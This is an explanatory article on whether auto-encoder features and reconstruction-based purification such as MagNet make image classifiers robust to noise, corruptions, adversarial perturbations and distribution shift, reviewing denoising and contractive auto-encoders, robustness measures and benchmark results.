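# Auto-encoder features and robustness to input perturbations

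## Auto-encoders, perturbations and how robustness is measured

An auto-encoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed version. Training one requires no labels because the input is also the target. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) traces the idea to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986. People have since used auto-encoders to compress data, detect anomalies and produce features, which are numbers that describe an input and that another model takes as its input. Since 2008, researchers have also claimed that auto-encoders make a system more robust, meaning that its answers stay correct when something disturbs the input in a way that should not matter. How far this holds depends greatly on the kind of disturbance and how one measures its effect.

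### How an auto-encoder works

The encoder is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$, say the 784 pixel values of a small image of a handwritten digit, to a vector $h = f(x)$ called the code. The decoder $g$ maps the code back to an image, $g(h)$. The reconstruction error $L$ measures how far the rebuilt image lies from the original, often as the squared distance $\|x - g(h)\|^2$. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to make the total error over the training examples $x^{(t)}$ as small as possible, an objective that *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, writes as

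$$\sum_t L\big(x^{(t)},\, g(f(x^{(t)}))\big).$$

A network can minimize this objective by simply copying its input. It then has zero reconstruction error on everything, even television static, but its code is no more informative than the raw pixels. The designer wants low error on inputs that resemble the training data and high error on most others, and so has to keep the network from copying every input.

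The oldest obstacle to copying the input is a narrow code, or bottleneck. Thirty numbers cannot record 784 arbitrary pixel values, so low error is possible only if the code captures regularities that the training images share. (With a linear encoder and decoder and squared error, the code spans the same subspace as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.) According to *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026), a small bottleneck can lose information and degrade the reconstruction, while a large one keeps detail but may overfit and yield less effective features. *Autoencoders* (Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes, 2020) points out that even a code of one number can overfit if the encoder is powerful enough to give every training example its own index and the decoder is powerful enough to look it up. Such a network memorises its training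 set without capturing anything general about digits.

The alternative is a regulariser, a change to the training objective that rules out plain copying even when the code is wider than the input. A sparse auto-encoder penalises active code entries, so that only a few differ from zero. A denoising auto-encoder has to recover the clean input from a corrupted copy, and a contractive auto-encoder penalises how fast its code changes with the input. *Representation Learning* interprets all three in the same way. The regulariser pushes the code towards being constant, while the reconstruction error pushes it to keep just enough information to tell the training examples apart. Much of the hope that auto-encoder features will be robust to perturbations rests on the balance between these two pressures.

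### The data manifold

The geometry of the data might help resolve this tension. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of digits, are 28 by 28 pixels. Almost any random setting of those 784 pixels looks like static, and images of digits fill only a tiny part of the space. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural examples concentrate near a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the full space. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks on machine learning, suggests 10 or 50 dimensions for MNIST. Moving along the surface might slant a 7 or thicken its stroke, while moving off it gives an image that nobody would write.

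A code that tracked position along the manifold and ignored distance from it would discard most of a random disturbance, since only a few of the 784 directions run along the manifold. But the manifold picture is a loose hypothesis. *Representation Learning* allows that data points need not lie exactly on the manifold, and that it may consist of several disconnected pieces of different dimension. The hypothesis also doesn't rule out harmful changes along the manifold.

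### Two places for an auto-encoder in a larger system

To get features from an auto-encoder, engineers train it on unlabelled data, remove the decoder and put the encoder at the front of a classifier. Bank and colleagues say this is mainly for cases where data are plentiful but labels are scarce. Engineers can keep the encoder's weights fixed or adjust them further by training on the labelled examples. A simpler method is to fit a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to the encoder's outputs, called codes. Any robustness then has to come from the code, so a disturbed image should receive nearly the same code as the original, or at least one that leads to the same answer.

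An auto-encoder can also be placed before a classifier, which then receives the reconstruction instead of the original input. This approach keeps the decoder, so the classifier receives an ordinary-looking image. *MagNet* (2017), a defence by Meng and Chen, works this way. Its "reformer" is designed to replace each input with a close approximation on or near the data manifold, which is then passed to the classifier. MagNet also includes a detector, which rejects inputs with a large reconstruction error. Cleaning an input with a generative or reconstructing model before classification is called purification.

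### Four kinds of perturbation

A perturbation, in the broad sense, is any change to an input that should not change the correct answer. Results for one kind of perturbation often do not hold for another, so it is useful to distinguish four kinds.

Random noise does not depend on the image or the classifier. For example, adding an independent random amount to every pixel in a photograph of a dog produces an effect like film grain. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) report in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that most networks used in practice change their prediction only when the noise has a very large variance.

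Common corruptions are degradations that weather, cameras and file formats cause, such as fog over a street scene. They overlap with random noise, since the usual test of common corruptions includes several kinds of noise.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an optimisation procedure picks to make a particular model make a mistake. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show a photograph with faint, barely visible patterns added that cause VGG-16, an image classifier, to give a wrong label. They explain that a network can withstand heavy random noise and still fail on these perturbations because the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, is far from a typical image in most directions but very close in a few. Random noise almost never points in one of those few directions, but an optimiser finds them easily.

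Distribution shift is a difference between the population that supplied the training data and the population the model encounters in use, as when a classifier trained on photographs receives a cartoon of a lighthouse. Nobody has altered the cartoon, so it has no clean original to compare against. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) explains that evaluators therefore use ordinary photographs of the same classes as the baseline.

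### What an attacker may do and know

If the size of a perturbation were unlimited, an attacker could replace the picture with another one, so attacks are usually limited by a bound $\epsilon$ on some norm of the perturbation $\delta$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and $\epsilon$. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, include a model trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 4/255, which lets every pixel value move by up to four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) uses attacks of only 0.5/255, on the grounds that models without adversarial training (training on adversarial examples)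 are highly susceptible to such attacks.

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the perturbation. A white-box attacker has full access to the network, including its parameters, and can therefore compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. When an auto-encoder sits in front of the classifier, an attacker may know about one model but not the other. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) describes an "oblivious" attacker, who knows the classifier's parameters but is unaware of MagNet. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) describes a grey-box attacker, who knows the classifier's parameters and knows that MagNet protects it, but lacks the parameters of the auto-encoders. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence,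 including the auto-encoder. An attack described only as "white-box" may therefore have full access to the classifier but no knowledge of the defence.

### The measures

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. With $y$ for the correct label, $F$ for the whole system and $\delta_\epsilon(x)$ for the worst perturbation of $x$ within the limit, it is

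$$P\big(F(x + \delta_\epsilon(x)) = y\big).$$

Average adversarial distortion does not use the fixed limit. It is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, averaged over inputs, so a higher value means that the decision boundary lies further from the data. Computing either measure exactly is usually infeasible, so evaluators use attacks to approximate it. A weak attack misses some perturbations that would change the prediction, and so overestimates robustness on both measures. The safest reading of these estimates is as upper bounds, unless a formal proof for the network provides a lower bound.

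Common corruptions call for an average instead of a worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, test a classifier on each type of corruption $c$ at five severities $s$, add up its error rates $E_{s,c}$, and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep image classifier:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

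The division stops the harder corruptions from dominating the average. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over 15 corruption types, usually quoted as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

Auto-encoder features, like any others, can lower mCE merely by improving accuracy on clean images. ResNet-50, a later and widely used classifier, scores 76.7. On clean images, however, its error rate is 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of about 55%, so it loses a good part of its lead under corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative version of the measure that subtracts the clean error first. On that version, robustness, if anything, declined between AlexNet and ResNet.

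Four test sets recur in this literature. All are based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes.

- ImageNet-C applies 15 synthetic corruptions, from the families of noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. (*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* counts 19, which fits the 15 plus the one extra type that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for each family.)
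- ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks and colleagues, holds 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes; the error rate of a ResNet-50 rises from 7.9% on ordinary images of those classes to 63.9% on the renditions.
- ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, assembled, contains 7,500 unmodified images from 200 classes that ResNet-50 models got wrong and that people classify with an estimated accuracy of about 90%.
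- ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.

ImageNet-A belongs under distribution shift, even though the "A" stands for adversarial. People selected its images for being hard, and no optimiser altered them.

### Coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the training data, including any corruption added to them, contain the variation that a model meets in use. ImageNet covers art poorly by design. Hendrycks and colleagues report that its annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." ImageNet-R tests models on the kinds of images that those instructions excluded.

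Training data can cover a corruption such as fog in two ways. The clean examples, which are inputs as the collectors found them, may include photographs of foggy streets ("clean" is relative, since a photograph from the web may already be a little blurred or compressed). Engineers can also add corruptions during training, such as synthetic fog painted over photographs taken in clear weather, and keep the original label or the original image as the target. This is why Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C and ask researchers to declare it if they do, though they allow other distortions such as uniform noise. Success on the noise used in training is evidence that a denoising auto-encoder can undo that noise, but very weak evidence that it can handle fog.

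### Why it matters, and three views

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists robustness as one of four research problems in AI safety. Robustness here means handling both rare events and adversaries. A self-driving car, for example, has to cope with a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down, and massive datasets have not made driving systems reliable in such cases. If a neural network screens for intruders or malicious software, an attacker can defeat it by disguising an input. Hendrycks and colleagues add that such an attacker has no reason to keep the change small, so success under a tight $\ell_p$ limit is only partly reassuring.

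Researchers hold three views of what auto-encoders can contribute to robustness. The first is that learning to reconstruct inputs, especially from damaged versions, produces features that stay stable when the input changes. The second is that the reconstruction itself helps, because it can move a perturbed input back towards the data manifold before a classifier receives it. The third, more sceptical view is that both benefits extend only as far as the training data's coverage.

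## The view that learning to reconstruct produces stable features

The argument for this view starts from the redundancy of images. Hundreds of pixels together show that a handwritten 6 has a closed loop, and hardly any one of them is essential. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, argued that a good code captures structure of this kind, so it should be recoverable from only part of the image. They pointed out that people easily recognise partly hidden objects. Their criterion, robustness to partial destruction of the input, requires a partly destroyed image to get almost the same code as the intact one.

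Deep networks that started from random weights often trained badly, and researchers had recently found that training each layer without labels first (pretraining) helped a great deal. *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010) gives an extreme case: on one ten-class problem, a network with three hidden layers and no pretraining had an error rate above 89%, about the same as guessing. The open question was which unsupervised objective produced the best starting weights. Vincent and colleagues proposed robustness to damaged inputs for this purpose, not as a defense for classifiers.

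### How a denoising auto-encoder learns

A training image $x$ of a 6 has 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. Building a classifier from such images takes six steps.

1. Corrupt the image. The algorithm picks a fraction $\nu$ of the pixels at random, say 25%, and sets them to 0, which gives a damaged image $\tilde{x}$. It picks a new set of pixels each time the same 6 comes round.
2. Encode the damaged image. The code is $h = s(W\tilde{x} + b)$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a vector of offsets and $s(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes every entry into the range from 0 to 1.
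3. Decode the code into a full image, $z = s(W'h + b')$.
4. Compare $z$ with the clean image $x$, and adjust the weights to reduce the error.
5. Stack the layers. Run the trained encoder on undamaged images and treat the resulting codes as the data for a second denoising auto-encoder, which damages those codes and learns to restore them. A third layer follows in the same way.
6. Fine-tune. Discard the decoders, put a classification layer on top, and train the whole network on labelled, undamaged images.

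The first four steps minimise

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim q(\tilde{x}\mid x^{(t)})}\Big[L\big(x^{(t)},\, g(f(\tilde{x}))\big)\Big],$$

where $q$ stands for the corruption process. The encoder receives the damaged image, while the error still refers to the clean one. That small change rules out copying, because a perfect copy of $\tilde{x}$ has holes in it. The code no longer has to be narrow, and in the 2008 experiments the best first layers typically had about 2,000 entries for 784 pixels.

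To fill a gap in the loop of a 6, the network has to use the ink on either side of it, and heavier damage forces it to use pixels further away. The learned weights fit this account. Vincent and colleagues displayed the weights feeding each code entry, called a filter, as a small image. When they trained on MNIST without corruption, most filters looked like random grey patches. With 25% or 50% of the pixels masked, many more looked like pen strokes or parts of digits. On patches of natural photographs, training with Gaussian noise produced detectors for edges at particular angles. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did not produce such detectors at any of the ten strengths they tried.

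They also argue from information theory that lowering the denoising error raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the clean image and the code, even though the encoder receives only the damaged image. This mutual information measures how much the code reveals about the clean image. In the geometric picture, damage usually moves an image off the data manifold, and the auto-encoder learns to bring it back, making larger corrections to images that are further away. The code then works roughly as coordinates on the manifold.

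However, the corruption stops once each layer has finished its own training. Fine-tuning in step 6 uses only clean images and the classification error, so nothing in that step keeps the codes stable. Any robustness in the finished classifier must come from pretraining.

### What the benchmarks measured

The 2010 experiments cover ten classification problems: MNIST, five harder variants, three tasks with artificial shapes and one with music clips. The table gives the test error, in per cent, for three ways of pretraining a network with three hidden layers. The deep belief network was a strong competing method at the time. It stacks restricted Boltzmann machines, which are probabilistic models of the input, instead of auto-encoders.

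| Problem | Ordinary auto-encoder | Denoising auto-encoder | Deep belief network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50,000 training digits | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| MNIST, 10,000 training digits | 3.46 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Rotated digits | 10.30 | 9.53 | 10.30 |
| Digits on random-pixel backgrounds | 11.28 | 10.30 | 6.73 |
| Digits on photographic backgrounds | 23.00 | 16.68 | 16.31 |
| Rotated digits on photographic backgrounds | 51.93 | 43.76 | 47.39 |
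| Tall or wide rectangles | 2.41 | 1.99 | 2.60 |
| The same, with photographic textures | 24.05 | 21.59 | 22.50 |
| Convex or non-convex shapes | 18.41 | 19.06 | 18.63 |
| Musical genre from short clips | 16.15 | 16.02 | 18.38 |

Denoising did better than ordinary reconstruction on nine of the ten problems, and on seven of them the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The gains were largest for images of a digit with a photograph as the background.

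But these tests all measure ordinary accuracy. The classifier for rotated digits trained on 10,000 rotated digits, and its test digits had the same kind of rotation. Nobody damaged the test images further or searched for perturbations that would fool the network. The results are therefore good evidence that learning to repair inputs yields useful features, but we can't tell from error rates on clean test images whether the codes are also stable.

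The random-pixel backgrounds are the closest to noise in the table, and on them the denoising auto-encoder did much worse than the deep belief network. Vincent and colleagues explain that independent noise in each pixel fits the assumptions of a restricted Boltzmann machine, so the noise stays out of its code. Changing the corruption closed only part of the gap. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully black or white, reduced the error to 8.52% when they also gave the damaged pixels extra weight in the reconstruction error. Gaussian noise gave 11.73%, no better than an ordinary auto-encoder. Even within this benchmark, the results depended a good deal on which noise the designers picked.

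Two of their other experiments make the features look better. In the first, they trained support vector machines on the codes before any fine-tuning. On rotated digits, a linear support vector machine had an error rate of 43.47% with raw pixels and 10.00% with the third layer's codes. Codes from encoders with random weights got worse with each layer, so the improvement came from the training and not just the extra processing. In the second, they compared denoising pretraining with training classifiers on noisy images. On three data sets, training on noisy images sometimes helped a little and sometimes hurt, while denoising pretraining did clearly better. This is evidence against the idea that the noise helps only by enlarging the training set.

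### Penalising the sensitivity of the code

Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, saw a mismatch between the denoising objective and its motivation. The objective rewards a stable reconstruction, but a classifier uses only the code, which can change when the input is perturbed as long as the decoder cancels the change. They proposed to penalise changes in the code itself.

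Suppose that a small random disturbance $\epsilon$ hits the input, independent in every pixel and with variance $\sigma^2$. The code then moves by roughly $J_f(x)\,\epsilon$, where the Jacobian $J_f(x)$ is the matrix of all the partial derivatives $\partial h_i/\partial x_j$. The average squared movement is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)\|^2 \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon^\top J_f^\top J_f\,\epsilon\big] = \sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(J_f^\top J_f\big) = \sigma^2\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}\right)^2.$$

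The double sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, $\|J_f(x)\|_F^2$. A contractive auto-encoder adds it to the reconstruction error, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much stability should count:

$$\sum_t \Big( L\big(x^{(t)}, g(f(x^{(t)}))\big) + \lambda\,\|J_f(x^{(t)})\|_F^2 \Big).$$

For a sigmoid encoder the penalty has a simple form,

$$\|J_f(x)\|_F^2 = \sum_i \big(h_i(1-h_i)\big)^2 \sum_j W_{ij}^2,$$

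and it costs about as much to compute as the reconstruction error. A code entry can be insensitive because its weights are small, or because its value sits close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is almost flat. On MNIST, 86% of the contractive auto-encoder's entries were below 0.05 or above 0.95, against 50% for an ordinary auto-encoder. Rifai and colleagues add that sparse auto-encoders with sigmoid units are probably contractive too, since most of their entries sit near 0.

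An encoder could satisfy the penalty without making its features more stable if it shrank every code by a factor of a thousand and the decoder multiplied it back up. Rifai and colleagues prevent this by making the decoder use the transpose of the encoder's weights ($W' = W^\top$).

The penalty also limits an adversary, at least close to a training example. To first order, no perturbation of length $\|\epsilon\|$ can move the code further than $\|J_f(x)\|_F\,\|\epsilon\|$. This doesn't protect the classifier by itself, because the codes of 4s and 9s may have moved closer together as well. (Deep Contractive Networks, a later defence, applied a similar penalty layer by layer with adversarial perturbations in mind.)

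As evidence, Rifai and colleagues compared each encoder's test error with its average Jacobian norm. On MNIST, with one hidden layer, the contractive auto-encoder had the smallest norm ($0.73 \times 10^{-4}$) and the lowest error (1.14%). A denoising auto-encoder with Gaussian noise had slightly higher values ($0.86 \times 10^{-4}$ and 1.18%), and the ordinary auto-encoder had the highest ($17.5 \times 10^{-4}$ and 1.78%). They report a strong correlation between norm and error, and the same pattern on small grey-scale photographs.

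This comparison is more relevant than the earlier benchmarks because it measures both stability and usefulness. However, it covers only five or six models per data set, and a smaller norm did not always go with a lower error. On MNIST, the auto-encoder with masking noise had a larger norm than the one with weight decay but a lower error. The test images were also clean, and the norms were those of the encoders before fine-tuning, so they describe the classifier's starting point, not the finished classifier.

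On the harder problems, two contractive layers had lower error rates than three denoising layers on the small MNIST set (2.48% against 2.84%) and plain rectangles (1.21% against 1.99%), but a higher error rate on rotated digits with photographic backgrounds (45.23% against 43.76%).

### Why the code stays sensitive along the data

The penalty treats all directions alike, and the reconstruction error counteracts it only in some of them.

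A training set might contain a 6 and a slightly more slanted 6. If the encoder ignored slant, both images would have the same code, so the decoder would produce the same output for both and at least one reconstruction would be wrong. No training image looks like the first 6 with a faint speckle over it, so the encoder can give the speckled and clean versions the same code without increasing reconstruction error on the training set.

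A linear auto-encoder shows the trade in numbers. Take a single direction in which the data have variance $v$, and let the encoder multiply it by $a$. With shared weights the decoder multiplies by $a$ again, so the reconstruction is $a^2$ times the input. The cost in that direction is

$$v\,(1-a^2)^2 + \lambda a^2,$$

and the minimum lies at $a^2 = 1 - \lambda/(2v)$ as long as $v$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. Below that threshold the best choice is $a = 0$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a direction with variance 1 keeps 95% of its size in the reconstruction, while a direction with variance 0.01 disappears from the code altogether.

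A linear encoder is most sensitive to the same input directions everywhere. A sigmoid encoder can be most sensitive to different directions around each example, which is necessary if the manifold curves. Rifai and colleagues checked this using the singular values of the Jacobian, which measure how far the code moves for a unit step in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The contractive auto-encoder had only a few large singular values, as expected near a low-dimensional surface. The denoising auto-encoder showed this pattern less strongly, and ordinary auto-encoders did not show it, with or without weight decay.

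The contractive auto-encoder was also tested on random points at increasing distances from a held-out image. The test measured the ratio of the change in the code to the change in the input. This ratio was smallest close to the image and grew with distance, up to about the greatest distance between two training examples. So the code changes little near an example but still differs between examples that are far apart. This is useful because shrinking all distances equally would only change the scale.

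One weakness is that the penalty applies at the training points and nowhere else. An encoder could be flat exactly at each 6 in the training set and steep a short way off. A higher-order version therefore adds a penalty on the Hessian, the second derivatives of the code, which measure how quickly the Jacobian itself changes. Computing all of them is expensive, so the method estimates their size by comparing Jacobians at nearby points,

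$$\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\big\|J_f(x) - J_f(x+\epsilon)\big\|_F^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is again small random noise and $\gamma$ is another weight. If the Jacobian is small at $x$ and hardly changes in the neighbourhood, then the code is stable over the whole neighbourhood. How wide this neighbourhood is depends on the size of the noise and on how well the training went.

### A step towards denser data

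Denoising and contraction are closely related. In *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) expand the denoising error as a Taylor series for small Gaussian noise. With squared error, this gives the ordinary reconstruction error plus $\sigma^2\|J_{g\circ f}(x)\|_F^2$ and a term that shrinks as the reconstruction improves. The Jacobian term is a contractive penalty on the whole reconstruction $g(f(x))$ instead of the code.

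Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, went on to ask what the best possible reconstruction looks like. Write $p$ for the probability density of the clean data and $p_\sigma$ for the density after adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Under squared error, the best answer to a noisy input $\tilde{x}$ is the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one is. Differentiating the noisy density gives

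$$\nabla p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \int p(x)\,\mathcal{N}(\tilde{x};\,x,\,\sigma^2 I)\,\frac{x-\tilde{x}}{\sigma^2}\,dx,$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density of the noise. Dividing both sides by $p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$ turns the right-hand side into that weighted average minus $\tilde{x}$, all over $\sigma^2$. The best reconstruction is therefore

$$r^*(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x} + \sigma^2\,\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}).$$

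This holds for any amount of Gaussian noise. As the noise shrinks, $p_\sigma$ approaches $p$, and the formula becomes Alain and Bengio's result,

$$r^*(x) = x + \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(x) + o(\sigma^2).$$

The gradient $\nabla\log p(x)$, known as the score, points in the direction in which the data density increases fastest. A well-trained denoising auto-encoder thus moves each input a short way towards more typical data, although its training never uses an explicit formula for the density. This result is probably the best theoretical support for the view. It replaces a loose picture of projecting onto a manifold with an exact statement, and it doesn't depend on the network's architecture.

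The statement, however, assumes unlimited capacity, unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Alain and Bengio also trained a denoising auto-encoder on points along a two-dimensional spiral, and its corrections mostly pointed towards the nearest part of the spiral. They warn that with limited data and small noise the network can behave badly far from the training points. Because results varied between runs, they trained it several times and show two of the most visually appealing outcomes. Halfway between two arms of the spiral the correction is almost zero, and on either side it points towards the nearer arm. If the arms were different classes, a perturbation that moved a point past the midpoint would be corrected towards the wrong class.

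### A worked example in two dimensions

Let the data have two coordinates, both Gaussian and centred on 0, with variance 1 on one axis and 0.01 on the other. The points form an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, a crude version of a manifold with some thickness. Add noise of variance 0.1 to both coordinates. On an axis where the clean data have variance $v$, the noisy data have variance $v + 0.1$, and the formula for $r^*$ gives

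$$r^*(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x} - \frac{0.1}{v+0.1}\,\tilde{x} = \frac{v}{v+0.1}\,\tilde{x}.$$

The best denoiser multiplies the wide axis by $1/1.1 \approx 0.909$ and the thin axis by $0.01/0.11 \approx 0.091$. It therefore shrinks a perturbation of 0.5 to 0.045 along the thin axis, where 0.5 is five standard deviations, but only to 0.455 along the wide axis.

The denoiser is not making a mistake on the wide axis. Half a standard deviation is an unremarkable distance there, and a shifted point looks just like a different clean point. No method that knows only the density of the data could undo the push. (A denoiser built for noise of variance 0.1 also keeps these factors whatever noise it later meets.)

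The small-noise formula is accurate only when the noise variance is small compared with the variance of the data along each axis. On the wide axis it gives a factor of $1 - 0.1/1 = 0.9$, close to the exact 0.909. On the thin axis, where the noise variance is ten times that of the data, it gives $1 - 0.1/0.01 = -9$, which would move the input far out on the other side.

The example also supports the complaint about denoising that led to the contractive penalty. Suppose the code measures each coordinate in units of its own standard deviation, so that the decoder multiplies the two code entries by 1 and 0.1. To get the right overall factors, the encoder must multiply both inputs by 0.909. A push of 0.5 then moves the code by 0.455 on either axis, and all the extra protection on the thin axis comes from the decoder. A classifier using this code would not get that protection unless it learned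 to give the second entry little weight. With shared weights, the encoder and decoder split the shrinking equally, and the same push on the thin axis moves the code by about 0.15.

Auto-encoder features preserve perturbations along the data manifold, and how much this matters depends on where the classes lie. *The Manifold Tangent Classifier* (Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, 2011) uses higher-order contractive auto-encoders to map the manifold piece by piece, and assumes that different classes occupy separate manifolds with few data in between. If so, a 7 moved along its manifold stays a 7, and the perturbations that auto-encoders preserve are mostly harmless. This doesn't always hold. When Vincent and colleagues generated digits from the codes of their stacked denoising auto-encoder, the model sometimes broke open the loop of an 8, so that the result looked like a 3.

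### Self-consistent variational auto-encoders

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) tested the view more directly in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*. The encoder of a variational auto-encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes instead of a single code, and its decoder can generate new images from randomly drawn codes. They found that when the decoder generates an image from a code, the encoder often assigns that image a quite different code. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded an image of a coloured digit, it drifted into other images. They traced the problem to training that constrains the encoder only at the training images, much as the first contractive penalty did.

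Their remedy uses the decoder to generate more images. The model encodes a training image to a code $Z$, decodes $Z$ into a new image, and encodes this image to a second code $Z'$. An extra term in the objective pulls $Z'$ towards $Z$. This trains the encoder to be consistent on many images near the training data, without using any attacks during training.

Cemgil and colleagues tested the features by freezing the encoder and training a linear classifier on its codes, using only clean images. They then attacked the encoder and classifier together with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the classifier's error within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$ (pixel values run from 0 to 1). The attack was white-box for the whole system because the gradients ran through the encoder. The table gives the percentage accuracy at recognising coloured MNIST digits.

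| Encoder | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variational | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| Self-consistent | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 |
| Ordinary, then trained further on its own generated images | 94.1 | 72.8 | 20.8 |
| Trained against attacks of size 0.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 1.8 |
| Trained against attacks of size 0.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 |

The first row is evidence against the simplest form of the view. An encoder had learned to reconstruct digits, and its codes supported 94% accuracy, but an attack of size 0.1 removed nearly all of that accuracy. Learning to reconstruct was not enough to make the features stable, but also requiring consistency helped.

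The self-consistent encoder nearly matched the one trained against attacks of size 0.1. Under attacks of size 0.2, it kept more than half of its accuracy, while the other encoder's accuracy fell to 1.8%. It seems to have gained a general smoothness that isn't tied to one size of attack. Training directly against attacks of size 0.2 still worked better, but it took about four times as much computation as training an ordinary variational auto-encoder, compared with one and a half times for self-consistency. Cemgil and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of robustness, so a stronger attack might lower all of these accuracies.

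Their results on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, are harder to interpret. Under attacks of size 0.1, the self-consistent encoder's accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 85.2% for detecting baldness and from 96.1% to 91.5% for moustaches, but it fell from 77.7% to 3.6% for smiling and from 81.0% to 7.3% for lipstick. Few of the faces are bald or have a moustache, so a classifier that almost always predicts "no" scores well on both and is hard to attack successfully. Smiles and lipstick each appear in nearly half of the photographs, so the classifier has to rely on the features, which gave almost no protection on these two tasks.

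## The view that a reconstruction step can clean a perturbed input

Purification changes the input image and leaves the classifier as it is. Meng and Chen argue that adversarial examples should lie off the data manifold with high probability, because an attacker's optimiser produces images that would not arise from handwriting or photography. Training on natural images does not constrain the classifier's output off the manifold. If a model of clean data moves the image back, the classifier again receives the kind of input it was trained on.

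A reconstruction step is attractive because the defender does not need to know the attack. Adversarial training requires examples of an attack and may protect against little else, whereas a cleaning auto-encoder needs only clean images for training. It can then process inputs for any classifier of such images without retraining the classifier.

The argument rests on three assumptions. First, the perturbation must move the input off the manifold, since reconstruction preserves changes along it. Second, the model must describe the manifold well, including between training examples. Third, returning the input to the manifold must preserve its class, which may not happen with a 4 so badly smudged that it lies closer to the 9s. Meng and Chen take their good results as evidence that suitable cleaning functions exist, but they concede that the attacks of the time may have been too weak.

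### MagNet

MagNet handles an input in three steps.

1. Reject the image if its reconstruction error is too large. On MNIST, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation digits.
2. Compare the classifier's probabilities for the image and for its reconstruction, and reject the image if they differ too much. This step catches some perturbations that barely raise the reconstruction error. Meng and Chen used it only on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.
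3. Pass the reconstruction to the classifier.

The auto-encoders are tiny, with three filters in most layers, and none was trained on adversarial examples. The one for CIFAR-10 is a denoising auto-encoder trained with slight Gaussian noise.

Meng and Chen counted MagNet as successful when it either rejected an adversarial example or classified it correctly. On MNIST, its success rate was above 99% against nine of ten attacks and 92.0% against the tenth. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 76.3% to 100%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

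Several of the MNIST attacks were very mild, and the undefended classifier still got 96.8% right under the weakest one. The three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, are a better test because they reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%. MagNet scored 92.0% to 99.8% against them on MNIST and 77.5% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10.

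In all these tests, the attacker knew everything about the classifier but did not have MagNet's parameters, and attacked only the classifier. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes perturbations that get past MagNet where the Carlini–Wagner attack fails, even though the attacker is still unaware of the defence.

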